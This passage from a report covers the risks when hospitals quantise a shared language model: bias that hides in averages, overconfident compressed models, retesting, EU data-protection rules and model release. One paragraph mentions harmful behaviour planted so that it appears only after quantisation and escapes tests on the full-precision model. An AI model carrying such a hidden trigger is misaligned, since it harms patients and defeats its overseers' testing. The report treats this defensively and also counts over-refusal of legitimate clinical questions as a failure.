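Average bias scores can be just as misleading. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study of 50 quantised models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, although the average scores changed by less than 2%. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found opposite shifts for different demographic groups that cancelled out in the average. They also found that compressed models often stayed confident about facts they had lost, so a doctor reading a fluent summary would have no hint that the model has lost information about the drug it describes.

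Someone can also plant harmful behaviour that appears only after quantisation. Kadadekar and Kaya both cite research that demonstrated this. Tests on the full-precision model can't rule it out, which is another reason to download the model from its publisher and to test the compressed file.

After every change to the model, including a new bit width, the hospitals should therefore retest:

- **Refusals in both directions.** The model should still refuse harmful requests and still answer legitimate ones. Emergency doctors need to ask about lethal doses, so a model that refuses such questions is also a failure.
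- **Results by patient group.** Age, sex, ethnicity and language are the obvious groups to separate.
- **Confidence.** The testers should look at how sure the model sounds on questions that the original got right and the compressed version gets wrong.
- **Private details.** They should check whether the model gives out personal information when someone asks for it.
- **Calculations and structured output.** Dosage arithmetic and entries for other software can fail while ordinary text still reads well.

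### How European authorities treat updates and models

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats federated learning as a way to reduce risk. Sending updates exposes less than sending the records, and a single breach is unlikely to reach all the data. But the EDPS warns against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous.

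The organisations have to assess each case, and they should assess the updates at the start of the project. The main question for updates is whether someone could extract information about a person from what the participants exchange. The EDPS paper discusses weights and gradients, but the same question makes sense for masks, calibration sums and predictions. If someone could extract such information, data protection law still applies and the hospitals need safeguards.

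The paper also says that reconstruction is difficult and works for only a fraction of the training data. That may not hold for a hospital's own system, because the attacks on language models described earlier recovered nearly all the text from some small updates.

For the finished model, the EDPS refers to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A differential privacy guarantee and an audit with planted records would both be useful evidence of this, but the fact that the records were never shared would not be enough.

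### Who is responsible, and who may release the model

Under EU law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller and carries the main responsibility. Each hospital is normally the controller of its own records, and using federated learning doesn't change that. Hospitals that choose the purpose and method together may be joint controllers, who must agree on how to divide their duties. An outside company that runs the server only on their instructions would usually be a processor, which has narrower duties.

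A model that has already trained on a patient's records may retain traces of them after the patient withdraws consent. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning*, a law firm's overview, lists as an advantage that a withdrawal affects only the local site, which is true of the stored records but not necessarily of the model. Jiang and colleagues describe removing a participant's data from a trained language model as an open problem, because doing so may also erase other things the model has learned. This is another reason to use private records only where they clearly help.

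The agreement should have a separate clause on releasing the model. If personal data can be extracted from the model, sharing it may disclose data about patients from any of the hospitals. It is reasonable to require every hospital's consent before a release, and to name the exact versions covered, because several versions together can reveal more than one alone. The agreement also has to comply with the original model's licence and specify whether a hospital that leaves may keep using the compressed model.

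Existing federations offer some precedent for shared governance but little for shared compression. The Cancer AI Alliance and Swift's fraud-detection project train models jointly, but there is no report that either has compressed a large model. Hospitals that compressed one together would have to write most of their own rules.
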